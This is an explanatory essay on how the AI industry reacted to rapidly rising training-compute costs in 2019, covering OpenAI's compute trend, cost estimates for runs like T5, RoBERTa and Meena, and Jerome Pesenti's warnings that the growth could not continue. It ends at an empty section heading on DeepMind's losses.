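# How the AI industry reacted to rising compute costs in 2019: warnings of a limit and the raising of capital

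## What large AI experiments cost in 2019 and how fast the cost was rising

In the AI industry, "compute" means the calculation needed to train or run an AI system, and also the hardware that does it. From 2012 to 2018 the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell, and by 2019 the expense had begun to worry even large companies. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, said publicly that the growth could not continue and that nobody could afford experiments costing hundreds of millions of dollars. In the same year OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that had started as a nonprofit, created a company so that it could raise billions of dollars for compute, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Those warning of a limit and those raising capital had much the same evidence, which was a chart OpenAI had published in 2018 and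 some rough estimates of what individual experiments cost.

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as it works through data or practises a task. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run, and its size is the number of additions and multiplications the computers perform. Because these numbers are so large, OpenAI states them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a whole day, a little under 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit measures a total, so ten machines running for one day do the same amount of work as one machine running for ten days.

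### The trend that OpenAI measured

OpenAI published the chart in *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. It showed fifteen systems. The earliest was AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the current wave of interest in neural networks. The latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs from Google's laboratory DeepMind that taught themselves board games. OpenAI chose fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it, so the line doesn't describe ordinary projects. An appendix listed some important results that had needed very little compute. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

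OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. Where a paper described the network fully, it counted the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips had achieved about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a series that rises by more than five powers of ten. The estimate for Google's neural translation system was 79 petaflop/s-days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest essay for the forecasting project AI Impacts, gives 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero.

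Dividing 1,860 by 0.0058 gives about 320,000, and OpenAI's summary was that the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The best-fitting line doubled every 3.4 months. The two figures agree, since a 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and 18 doublings at that pace take just over five years, the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Over one year the growth factor is

2<sup>12/3.4</sup> ≈ 11.5,

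which OpenAI rounded to ten. (Carey and other early readers write 3.5 months, the figure in the post's first wording as AI Impacts quotes it. That gives 10.8 a year.) For comparison, Moore's law, the old regularity by which chips double in capacity about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the whole period.

Better chips explain only part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results on the chart came from one to eight graphics processors, or GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, beyond which extra chips brought diminishing returns. New methods then let researchers make good use of more chips. One was architecture search, in which a computer trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design; one such search used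 800 GPUs for 28 days. Google also began to build its own chips for neural networks, called TPUs.

In November 2019 OpenAI added an addendum to its chart of compute use, covering older systems back to the perceptron of 1959. The compute used by these systems doubled about every two years until around 2012, when growth became much faster. The older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but the change is far too large for that to matter. OpenAI attributed it to some mixture of what earlier computers had allowed and what people had been willing to spend. It also noted that the field's booms and busts had barely affected the compute that researchers used. The addendum included no newer systems. The chart's most recent point was still AlphaZero, from December 2017, so anyone who quoted the tenfold trend in late 2019 was relying on data that ended nearly two years earlier.

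### From compute to dollars

A tenfold rise in compute costs ten times as much only if a dollar keeps buying the same amount of calculation. That amount is the price-performance of the hardware, and it improves over time, so

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance.

Carey assumed that price-performance improves tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year. The faster rate was the long-run average and the slower one was the recent rate. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI training runs, uses a doubling every two and a half years for GPUs, or a factor of 1.3 a year. At that rate, the tenfold yearly trend would still have meant costs rising about 7.6-fold a year.

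The starting cost is harder to establish because laboratories rarely published it. Outsiders estimated it from the hardware and training times in the papers, usually at cloud rental prices. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) did this for several language systems in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, reportedly trained on 32 TPU chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours. The run would have cost $12,902 at $2.40 per chip-hour, the price for capacity that the cloud company may withdraw at any moment, and $43,008 at the full price of $8.

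Estimates of what other language models of 2018 and 2019 cost to train come from several sources. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) gives a figure for BERT-Large, Google's model for interpreting text. The figure for XLNet, a rival to BERT, comes from a tweet by the entrepreneur Elliot Turner that Synced (2019) reported. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, estimated the cost of Facebook's RoBERTa Large, and Stanford HAI, the institute behind the survey, repeats the number. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020), a short guide from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, gives an estimate for T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Epoch AI has estimated the cost of many of the same training runs, and its figures are consistently lower.

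| System | Developer and date | Estimate at rental prices | Source of that estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google, 2018 | $7,000 | *An Overview on Language Models* | |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | $12,902 to $43,008 | Strubell and colleagues | $4,000 |
| XLNet | Carnegie Mellon and Google, June 2019 | $245,000 | Synced | $10,000 |
| RoBERTa Large | Facebook and University of Washington, July 2019 | $160,000 | Stanford HAI | $90,000 |
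| Megatron-LM | Nvidia, September 2019 | | | $100,000 |
| Megatron-BERT | Nvidia, September 2019 | | | $200,000 |
| T5, largest version | Google, 2019 | well over $1.3 million | Sharir and colleagues | |

Some of the disagreement is about what "cost" means. A laboratory that rents chips also pays the cloud company's profit margin. One that owns its chips loses only the value they lose during the run, but must first pay for the whole cluster. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared these methods over several years of large runs. Rental prices gave totals about twice as high as the loss in hardware value plus electricity, while buying the hardware outright cost ten to a hundred times as much as the value it lost during a run. Even with one method, they expect an individual estimate to be off by as much as a factor of three to five.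 The gap for XLNet is larger than that, and Turner's figure is best treated as a high estimate.

The cost also depended on the type of chip. Strubell and colleagues estimated that one architecture search for a translation system would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million on GPUs, and $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs.

The most expensive run on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. It would have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, but Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of those prices. That puts the final run near $3 million and the whole experiment between $3 million and $10 million. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also mentioned a figure of up to $35 million, but this was for the hardware the system trained on, which other projects shared. Epoch AI estimates that the final run cost $1.5 million, and finds that no run cost more until about four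 years later.

Pesenti put the cost of the top experiments of 2019 in seven figures. That is high for a single training run, since T5 barely reaches seven figures among the language models in the table and the others fall well short. But "experiment" can reasonably mean a whole project, including its many unpublished runs. Sharir and colleagues suggest budgeting for as many as two configurations of a model with ten runs each. On that basis, a model of GPT-2's size costs $1.6 million, compared with $80,000 for one run. For T5 they assumed two or three runs of the largest version and hundreds of small ones, and estimated a total of perhaps $10 million. Strubell and colleagues had exact records for a far smaller academic language project, and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in its logs. One model cost at most $175 to train at cloud prices, while all the jobs together cost between $103,000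 and $350,000. With preparatory work included, seven figures is a fair description of the top end, and T5 may have reached eight. These figures exclude projects whose developers disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the cost.

### How long anyone could pay

The table extends the tenfold trend from a round figure of $5 million for a leading experiment. The last column adjusts for hardware price-performance doubling every two and a half years.

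| Time elapsed | Compute | Cost with no cheaper hardware | Cost with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1 year | 10 times | $50 million | $38 million |
| 2 years | 100 times | $500 million | $290 million |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | $5 billion | $2.2 billion |

Even if compute prices fall at the fastest rate Carey considered, with a dollar buying ten times as much compute every four years, the $5 billion experiment comes after four years instead of three. The starting figure matters just as little, because if $5 million is ten times too high, everything in the table happens about a year later.

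The growth rate is the weak point because it describes compute, and in 2019 nobody had a comparable series for dollar costs. Cottier and colleagues later reconstructed one and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016 to 2023.

In its 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. It thought both limits were some way off. The hardware used for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million by its estimate, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. Companies also owned large fleets of chips for running finished models, and they could switch some of these to training. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a committee of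 the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware.

In July 2018 Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried to estimate when the cost of AI experiments would reach its limit. Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, assumed that costs would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and considered who could conceivably pay. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion a year, and a company that put all of that into one experiment would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government had spent about 1 percent of national output on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The same share in 2018 was $200 billion, which would let the trend continue for five to six years. If specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend could go on for another three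 or four years, so Carey's outer bound was about ten years.

Carey correctly finds that compute takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold steps in a year. With the correction, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach the limit for private companies after about 3.5 to 4.2 years. The conclusion still holds, because Brockman's five years of growth would have taken costs beyond what any private company could afford. Carey was estimating when growth at this rate must end, and the calculation allows for a single experiment costing $20 billion.

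Carey thought another three and a half years of the trend might still bring experiments close to enough compute for general intelligence, given good algorithms. By then they would match a middling estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest essay for AI Impacts, which Garfinkel revised in February 2019, gave a less optimistic interpretation of the same chart. Most people had taken the chart as a sign that very capable systems were closer than they had thought. Garfinkel argued that the progress of 2012 to 2018 was already public, and the chart showed that it had taken far more compute than people had assumed. Each unit of compute had therefore produced less progress. If that progress depended on growth in compute that could not last, a slowdown was due fairly soon.

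Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, regarded this gloomier reading as the default. In drug development, spending has risen steeply while the flow of new drugs has stayed about level, and people in the field treat the rising spending as bad news. Treating AI differently requires an argument. One such argument is that abilities might arrive abruptly once compute passes some threshold, such as that of the human brain. Garfinkel granted that the chart would then be a reason to expect those abilities sooner, but doubted that anyone could establish the threshold well enough. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to both essays from March 2019, offered a partial defence of the optimists. If capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, learning that compute was higher than expected doesn't force a lower estimate of the algorithms, because capability isn't known precisely.

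The same reply projected that if the tenfold trend held, a leading project in late 2019 would use a hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and cost about $700 million. No published run came close. The entire T5 project cost perhaps $10 million. Its largest run used 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations by Epoch AI's count, or about 380 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of what AlphaGo Zero had needed two years earlier. Epoch AI later concluded that growth in the compute used by the largest runs had slowed around 2018.

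## Public warnings that the growth could not continue

Epoch AI found years later that the growth in compute had slowed around 2018, but in 2019 people in the industry still treated the tenfold trend as current. Pesenti did so publicly twice. He had held senior posts in IBM's Watson business and at the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI before he joined Facebook in 2018. At Facebook he ran both the research laboratory and the teams that applied AI to the company's products, so his own department incurred some of the costs that worried him.

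### Pesenti's talk in July and interview in December

In July 2019 Pesenti spoke at Transform, a conference held by the technology news site VentureBeat. He cited OpenAI's analysis and said the growing need for compute was "keeping me up at night" (VentureBeat, 2019). He said Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of the compute that companies like them could afford for one experiment. More compute still brought gains, he said, and he expected companies to keep using more of it, but he said "it will go slower, because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year".

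He proposed better software, and hardware and software tuned to work well together, instead of ever more chips. VentureBeat gave the example of Pluribus, a program able to take on world-class poker players, which Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced on the day of the talk. Training it used $150 of cloud computing, while a seven-figure experiment costs more than 6,000 times as much. But Pluribus plays a single game with fixed rules, and a program can produce as many practice hands as it needs, so its low cost is weak evidence that anyone could train a general language model cheaply.

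Pesenti made the second statement in December, in an interview with Will Knight of *Wired*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* quotes the main passage. Pesenti said the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment might now cost seven figures, but it would not go to nine or ten: "it's not possible, nobody can afford that". He said the field would at some point "hit the wall", and in many ways already had. Some areas had not yet reached the limit of scaling, but in most, researchers would have to weigh costs against benefits and get the most out of the compute they had. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, another report of the interview, adds that he thought deep learning, the use of large neural networks, worked best when scaled up.

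Pesenti had made two different claims. In July, he claimed that compute would keep rising, but by less than ten times a year. In December, he claimed that no single experiment would ever cost $100 million or more. A ceiling on cost would soon end tenfold growth, but growth could slow without a ceiling. If costs only doubled each year, a $5 million experiment would grow to $100 million in a little over four years and to $1 billion in under eight. Growth at that pace would be consistent with his July claim but contradict his December one.

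Pesenti gave no dates, but his figures imply that tenfold annual growth in cost had to end by about the end of 2021. At that rate, an experiment costing between $1 million and $10 million would reach his claimed ceiling of $100 million in one to two years. He did not mention eight-figure costs, which suggests that he thought experiments costing tens of millions of dollars were still possible.

Pesenti's wall was about cost, but some readers took it to be a limit on AI itself. Mic wrote that AI in its current form might be reaching its maximum capacity. Pesenti's wording made the two easy to confuse, because he introduced the point about cost by saying that "the rate of progress" was not sustainable. In the same interview, he also listed weaknesses that limit what deep learning can do however much is spent on it: it can spread human biases, it is hard to explain, and it lacks common sense.

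### The premise about who pays

Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The cost of a leading experiment rises about tenfold a year.
2. The budgets that pay for such experiments rise much more slowly.
3. Within a few years, therefore, the cost overtakes the budgets, and from then on it can grow only as fast as they do.

Pesenti said that costs were rising tenfold a year and that this growth could not continue, leaving unstated the premise that budgets grow much more slowly. The tenfold figure is less certain than he made it sound, since OpenAI's chart showed compute rather than cost and ended in 2017. Still, costs rising sevenfold a year would exceed a slowly growing budget almost as soon as costs rising tenfold. If the trend was still running in 2019, his conclusion that the growth rate could not last follows easily.

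The ceiling claim doesn't follow, because step 3 allows costs to keep rising with budgets. Even if budgets grew by only 30 percent a year, the cost of an experiment could rise from $5 million to $100 million in eleven or twelve years. Ruling that out requires assuming that nobody will ever have both the money and a good enough reason to spend it.

Amazon and Google already had the money for such experiments. Carey put the yearly research budget of either company at about $20 billion, so a $100 million experiment would have taken half a percent of it and a $1 billion experiment 5 percent. "Afford" must therefore have meant something closer to "justify", and whether a company can justify an experiment depends on the return it expects.

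Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, judged its research laboratory by what it contributed to products, although with more patience than he would give a product team, as Kahn reported in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (2020). The company had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product, and hesitated before setting up the laboratory in 2013. When Pesenti listed the laboratory's most valuable work for Kahn, he named the programming tool PyTorch, a system for recognising objects in images, automatic translation and RoBERTa, the language model that Facebook used to detect hate speech and bullying. Even by the higher estimate, training RoBERTa Large cost only $160,000. An experiment a thousand times as expensive would have passed Pesenti's ceiling, and it is hard to see which Facebook product could have justified it in 2019.

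OpenAI and DeepMind expected a different kind of return, because they were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Pesenti told Kahn that he did not believe in AGI and thought it a bad term, since human intelligence is not one general-purpose system either. He preferred narrower aims, such as software that can learn from less data. Someone who expects a single system to do most kinds of work can justify far more spending than someone who expects a better hate-speech filter, and can use that case to raise money from outside investors. Pesenti's argument leaves out such investors and covers only research funded from the existing budget of a company like Facebook or Google.

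### Warnings from companies that sold computing

Several other well-known figures said in 2019 that the trend would be hard to sustain. Most worked for companies that made computing hardware, and they usually concluded that the industry needed new kinds of hardware.

Dario Gil, the director of research at IBM, came closest to Pesenti's July position. According to *Crystal Ball Gazing* (Russell, 2019), he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September that doubling training compute every three and a half months was "unsustainable". He said that if the growth lasted long enough, training would consume all the energy in the world. Any energy use that keeps doubling would eventually do this, and Gil did not say when it would happen.

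IBM had a plan for roughly eight years of new chips, starting with digital ones that calculate at reduced precision. Later chips would mix digital and analogue circuits, and the last might be entirely analogue, using the physical properties of the device to do the multiplications and additions of training. Gil forecast that, even with billions of dollars of investment, hardware would improve at most about 2.5-fold a year, while the trend required 10.8-fold. At those rates, each year's largest experiment would cost 4.3 times as much as the last, even if all of the improvement reached buyers as lower prices. The cost of the largest experiment would then grow from $5 million to $100 million in about two years, compared with 15 months if computing got no cheaper.

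Gil wanted more efficient algorithms to close the gap. Russell reports that Gil mentioned an MIT method that trained video-recognition models up to three times faster than the best existing ones. Even with the new chips, the gap widened 4.3-fold a year, so a threefold saving would offset only about nine months of growth, and researchers would have needed roughly four such advances every three years. IBM had a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It promoted its Summit and Sierra supercomputers as machines for AI, and it was investing heavily in the technologies Gil presented as the way forward: brain-inspired chips, analogue computing and quantum computers.

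Intel used more dramatic language but made a weaker claim. Naveen Rao, who ran the chipmaker's AI products group, said at a company event in San Francisco on 12 November that AI was "reaching a breaking point in terms of computational hardware and memory". AIwire's *Intel AI Summit* (2019) reports that he immediately called purpose-built hardware necessary, naming the Nervana and Movidius chips that Intel was there to promote. He said existing designs could not efficiently deliver compute that doubled every three and a half months. Rao expected Intel to take in more than $3.5 billion from AI that year. At the same event, Intel said the complexity of AI models was growing about tenfold a year, with a "long runway" ahead, as ServeTheHome (2019) reported. Complexity here meant the number of parameters, not compute, but Intel was telling customers that growth would continue and that they should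 buy the chips for it.

One of Rao's colleagues was more cautious. Carey Kloss, who was in charge of Intel's designs for training chips, told The Next Platform that it was "going to be harder to continue scaling at this kind of pace". Kloss gave physical reasons:

- A chip package could hardly grow beyond 70 by 70 millimetres, about the size of a coaster.
- The connections that carry data between chips fill the edges of the chip, and within a couple of years they would reach the highest speed practical over a reasonable distance.
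- High-powered parts were already difficult to fit into existing racks, which can supply only so much electricity.

Limits like these restrict what one chip or rack can do. A buyer with enough money can still add racks, although each one adds less if the connections between chips are slow. Kloss's remarks therefore support the claim about the growth rate, but they do not address the most that anyone would spend.

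### Google's reliance on specialised chips

Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, may not belong in this group. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) compared OpenAI's chart with the record of general-purpose processors. Their performance had doubled every 18 months from 1985 to 2003 and every two years from then until 2010, but engineers now expected the next doubling to take 20 years. Dean called the timing unfortunate because demand for compute had surged just as improvement in these processors was slowing.

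Google had faced a similar problem years earlier, when it wanted to use neural networks for speech recognition. It roughly estimated that if better accuracy led people to use speech recognition more, running the new system on ordinary processors would require doubling the number of computers in its data centres. Google designed a specialised chip, the TPU, instead. Neural networks suit such a chip because they tolerate imprecise arithmetic and consist mostly of a few operations, especially multiplying large tables of numbers. Less precise multipliers need less circuitry, so many more fit on the same chip. A multiplier for the standard 32-bit number format needs 576 adding circuits, while one for the 16-bit format in Google's later TPUs needs 64.

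The first TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary processors and graphics chips. It could only run trained models, but the second and third generations could also train them. If a new design cut the cost of training by the same factor, it would offset 14 to 18 months of tenfold annual growth in compute, after which the designers would have to find another gain as large. Dean's remedy therefore postpones the problem, though a company could use the delay to earn money from the models it had trained.

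In December VentureBeat (2019) interviewed Dean at NeurIPS, a large research conference in Vancouver. He agreed that some large models took a lot of computation and were "reasonably expensive in terms of energy usage", and he urged researchers to look for methods that needed less. Most projects still trained a model from scratch, and he recommended training one model and adapting it to many tasks. But for 2020 he predicted models that handled several tasks and several kinds of data at larger scales than before, and he mentioned no limit. Google used its TPU chips in its own products and rented them to cloud customers, so it could gain from growth in compute as well as from savings.

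### The dispute between Brooks and Sutton

Two senior researchers had begun a related argument in March 2019. Richard Sutton is known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued that 70 years of AI research showed that general methods that exploit computation work better than methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this mainly to the falling price of computing. He wrote that most researchers worked as if the compute available to them would stay constant, but that far more always became available over slightly longer than a typical project.

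Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He wrote that only very large companies with very large budgets could supply the computation that many current networks needed. Individuals and even large university departments could no longer pay for it, which was "not a sustainable model for getting further in intelligent systems". Brooks also disputed Sutton's premise about prices, since chips were no longer improving at the old rate. He raised power consumption as another objection, noting that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

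Brooks worried about who would be shut out of research. That concern depends on large companies being able to pay, and it fits neither of Pesenti's claims. If only three or four companies ran experiments costing $1 billion each, other researchers would be shut out, as Brooks feared, but the ceiling claim would be wrong.

Sutton's essay, written four months before Pesenti's talk, opposes the advice to make the most of the compute one has. If Sutton is right, a researcher who spends two years getting more out of current machines may find that newer ones have made the work pointless. The essay is less useful against the growth-rate claim, because falling prices alone let compute grow only as fast as prices fall, and in 2019 that was far less than tenfold a year. The rest of the growth had to come from higher spending, which Sutton's argument about prices doesn't cover.

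### A rebuttal, and Pesenti's later comments

Analytics India Magazine replied directly to Pesenti in *Facebook's AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall*. It argued mainly that researchers had overcome earlier obstacles that looked permanent, and would find a way around this one. On compute, it cited Google's recent quantum computing result and the AI chips that Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel were developing. On cost, it suggested that companies could share the work through open-source projects, and noted that medicine and space technology had also coped with rising research costs.

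This is a weak rebuttal. The article misreports Pesenti's forecast as costs of eight or nine figures, when he had said that nine was impossible. It doesn't say how quickly chips or shared software would make experiments cheaper, so readers can't compare the savings with the growth they would have to offset. Google's quantum result concerned a specialised calculation and offered no practical way to train a neural network. The most useful part is the comparison with medicine and space, where governments or companies fund very expensive projects if they expect enough in return. This bears directly on Pesenti's assumption about who pays, but the article doesn't develop the point, and it concedes that rising costs would hurt AI.

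OpenAI had made a better counterargument a year before Pesenti spoke. When it published its chart, it pointed out that the largest training runs cost little compared with the world's spending on hardware. Pesenti relied on the chart, but he did not answer that point in his talk or in the published passages of the interview.

Pesenti discussed the cost of compute again in late 2022, after leaving the company, by then renamed Meta. In the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Jerome Pesenti*, he said that scale was "working amazingly well" and that the past year's progress had surprised him. Shortly before he left, Meta had switched on one of the largest computing clusters in existence. He would not give its price, but called it "staggeringly expensive". Many projects share a cluster, so even a very high price wouldn't show that a single experiment had passed the ceiling.

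The interviewer asked Pesenti whether it was a concern that so few organisations could train models at this scale. He said it was, but added, "I'm not seeing how we can avoid this, given how well it works". He still thought the field was wasteful and expected it to become more efficient, citing Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly available parameters, which he could run on his own computer. He also complained that the prices Meta had paid for graphics chips felt "like a racket", and said he had given money to other suppliers to encourage competition with Nvidia. He had an interest in cheaper computing because he was a large buyer of chips, while Intel and IBM wanted to sell more computing.

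Pesenti did not return to his 2019 forecast in that conversation, but he told Weights & Biases that the returns from AI in advertising and recommendations had justified his organisation's whole budget several times over. The organisation had a few thousand people by the time he left. Such returns give a company good reason to increase the budget, and his forecast had depended on such budgets staying too small for a $100 million experiment.

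## What companies with their own data centres did in 2019

In 2019, the year of Pesenti's warnings, Facebook trained two large language models, the second of which needed about three times as much compute as the first. Google and Nvidia trained models with many more parameters. All three companies used their own machines and could pay for the runs from existing budgets. Based on the published details, renting the same hardware for the most expensive of these runs would have cost a customer about $1.5 million.

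### Facebook's two language models

RoBERTa came out in July, the month of Pesenti's talk. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the design of Google's BERT and showed that Google had stopped training it too early. They used 1,024 of Nvidia's V100 graphics chips for about a day to train a model for 100,000 steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, here about 8,000 passages, and adjusts its parameters once. The best version trained for 500,000 steps, which would take about five days at the same speed:

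1,024 GPUs × 24 hours × 5 days ≈ 123,000 GPU-hours.

Stanford HAI's estimate of $160,000 for this model works out at $1.30 per GPU-hour.

The longer training brought modest gains. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the score on a standard question-answering test from 87.7 to 89.4. Liu and colleagues thought that even the 500,000-step version would probably improve with more training.

In November Facebook followed with XLM-R, a single model for 100 languages, described in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). Facebook trained it for 1.5 million steps on 500 V100s, with batches about the same size as RoBERTa's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so RoBERTa's speed gives a rough training time. RoBERTa completed a fifteenth as many steps in a day, which implies about 369,000 GPU-hours for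 XLM-R, or 31 days on 500 chips. At $1.30 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $480,000. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because XLM-R's vocabulary is five times as large, which adds work to every step.

Even at twice that hourly price, XLM-R would have cost just under $1 million, the bottom of the range Pesenti gave for top experiments. Facebook was therefore still increasing the size of its runs between his July talk and his December interview. This is consistent with his view that companies would keep using more compute, and the run cost far less than his $100 million ceiling.

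### Larger runs at Google and Nvidia

Google's T5 began as a comparison of training methods. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started with a model of 220 million parameters and changed one thing at a time. One experiment compared several ways to use four times as much compute. The original model scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Training it four times as long raised the score to 74.7, while a model four times as large scored 78.0.

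Cost limited experiments even at Google. Raffel and colleagues wanted to repeat every experiment to measure random variation, but judged this "prohibitively expensive". They repeated only the basic experiment ten times and assumed that the results of the others varied as much. They then trained the largest version of their model, with 11 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 30 times as many as in the basic experiment.

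Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, later published Google's measurements of this run. It used 512 third-generation TPU chips for 20 days, half of one of the 1,024-chip supercomputers that Google calls pods. In 2019 Google rented out a 32-core slice of a pod for $32 an hour, according to Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*. Each TPU device has four chips and eight cores, as TechTarget reported, so the price was $2 per chip-hour:

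512 chips × 24 hours × 20 days × $2 ≈ $490,000.

A customer who committed to a full year paid 37 percent less, which would bring the cost down to about $310,000. Sharir and colleagues, making an educated guess from outside the company, had estimated well over $1.3 million. The same price list casts doubt on an older estimate by Strubell and colleagues, who priced GPT-2's run at up to $8 per chip-hour. That was the price of a whole four-chip device, so their figures are four times too high unless the run's "32 chips" were really 32 devices.

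Google's most expensive run in the published measurements for 2019 was Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that it trained in December. Training used 1,024 chips for 30 days, which would have cost about $1.5 million to rent. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the run took 1.12 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 1,300 petaflop/s-days. That is nearly three times as much as T5, but 70 percent of the estimate for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier.

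Nvidia's Megatron-LM was partly a demonstration that the company's chips could handle such models. A language model with 8.3 billion parameters was too big to train on one GPU, so Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) divided the arithmetic in each layer among eight GPUs and ran 64 of these groups side by side on different text. GPUs that work together lose time exchanging results, but the 512 chips achieved about three-quarters of the speed of 512 chips working independently. The connections between chips, which worried Kloss at Intel, were not yet a serious obstacle at this size.

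Training took 2.1 days per 68,507 steps, so the full 300,000 steps took about 9.2 days, or 113,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $147,000 at the rate implied for RoBERTa. The largest model did best on the tests, and Shoeybi and colleagues called further increases in scale "a promising line of investigation". Nvidia, which sold the chips, had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

| Run | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Rental estimate |
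|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 512 V100 | 9.2 | 113,000 | $1.30 | $147,000 |
| RoBERTa, longest run | 1,024 V100 | about 5 | 123,000 | $1.30 | $160,000 |
| XLM-R | 500 V100 | about 31 | 369,000 | $1.30 | $480,000 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 246,000 | $2.00 | $490,000 |
| Meena | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 737,000 | $2.00 | $1.5 million |

These are estimates for single runs, and they leave out failed attempts and preparatory experiments.

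### What a run costs a company that owns the chips

The companies themselves paid less than the rental price, because an owner pays mainly for electricity and the chips' loss of value. Cottier and colleagues estimate that AI chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year, and for a short run the loss is roughly

share of value lost ≈ 0.32 × days of training ÷ 365.

T5's 20-day run used up 1.8 percent of the value of its 512 chips. A laboratory that had to buy the chips for this run alone would have paid nearly 60 times that amount. If Google had other work for the chips afterwards, it paid only the 1.8 percent, plus electricity and a share of the buildings and cooling. The run used 0.0007 percent of the electricity Google consumed in 2019.

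Much of the other work in these data centres comes from products. Nvidia estimated that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning computation goes into running finished models. Patterson and colleagues note that companies build data centres for peak demand, so machines often stand idle. A large training run can't just use these idle machines, because it needs hundreds of chips with fast connections for weeks at a time. Google trained its large models on separate supercomputers with their own networks. Microsoft had plenty of ordinary data centres but still had difficulty reproducing Google's BERT-Large.

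Teams that share hardware also compete for it. Patterson and colleagues argue that training large models at Google does not take capacity from other tasks in the data centre, but their argument concerns tasks that run on ordinary processors. Product teams may want the same TPUs to train their own models, and Google also rented TPUs to customers. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, a research run costs the company little more than electricity, since the chips lose value whether or not they are used. If a customer would have rented them, T5 cost Google up to $490,000 in lost revenue. At Facebook, a month-long run on 500 GPUs could delay other work in Pesenti's own department.

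An internal laboratory can therefore do a run of T5's size without raising money, as long as a manager agrees that the run is a better use of the machines than the other jobs waiting for them. Getting that agreement becomes harder as runs grow. If a run needs more chips than the company has spare, the company has to buy new hardware, and the laboratory has to justify the full purchase price.

### DeepMind's losses and who paid for them

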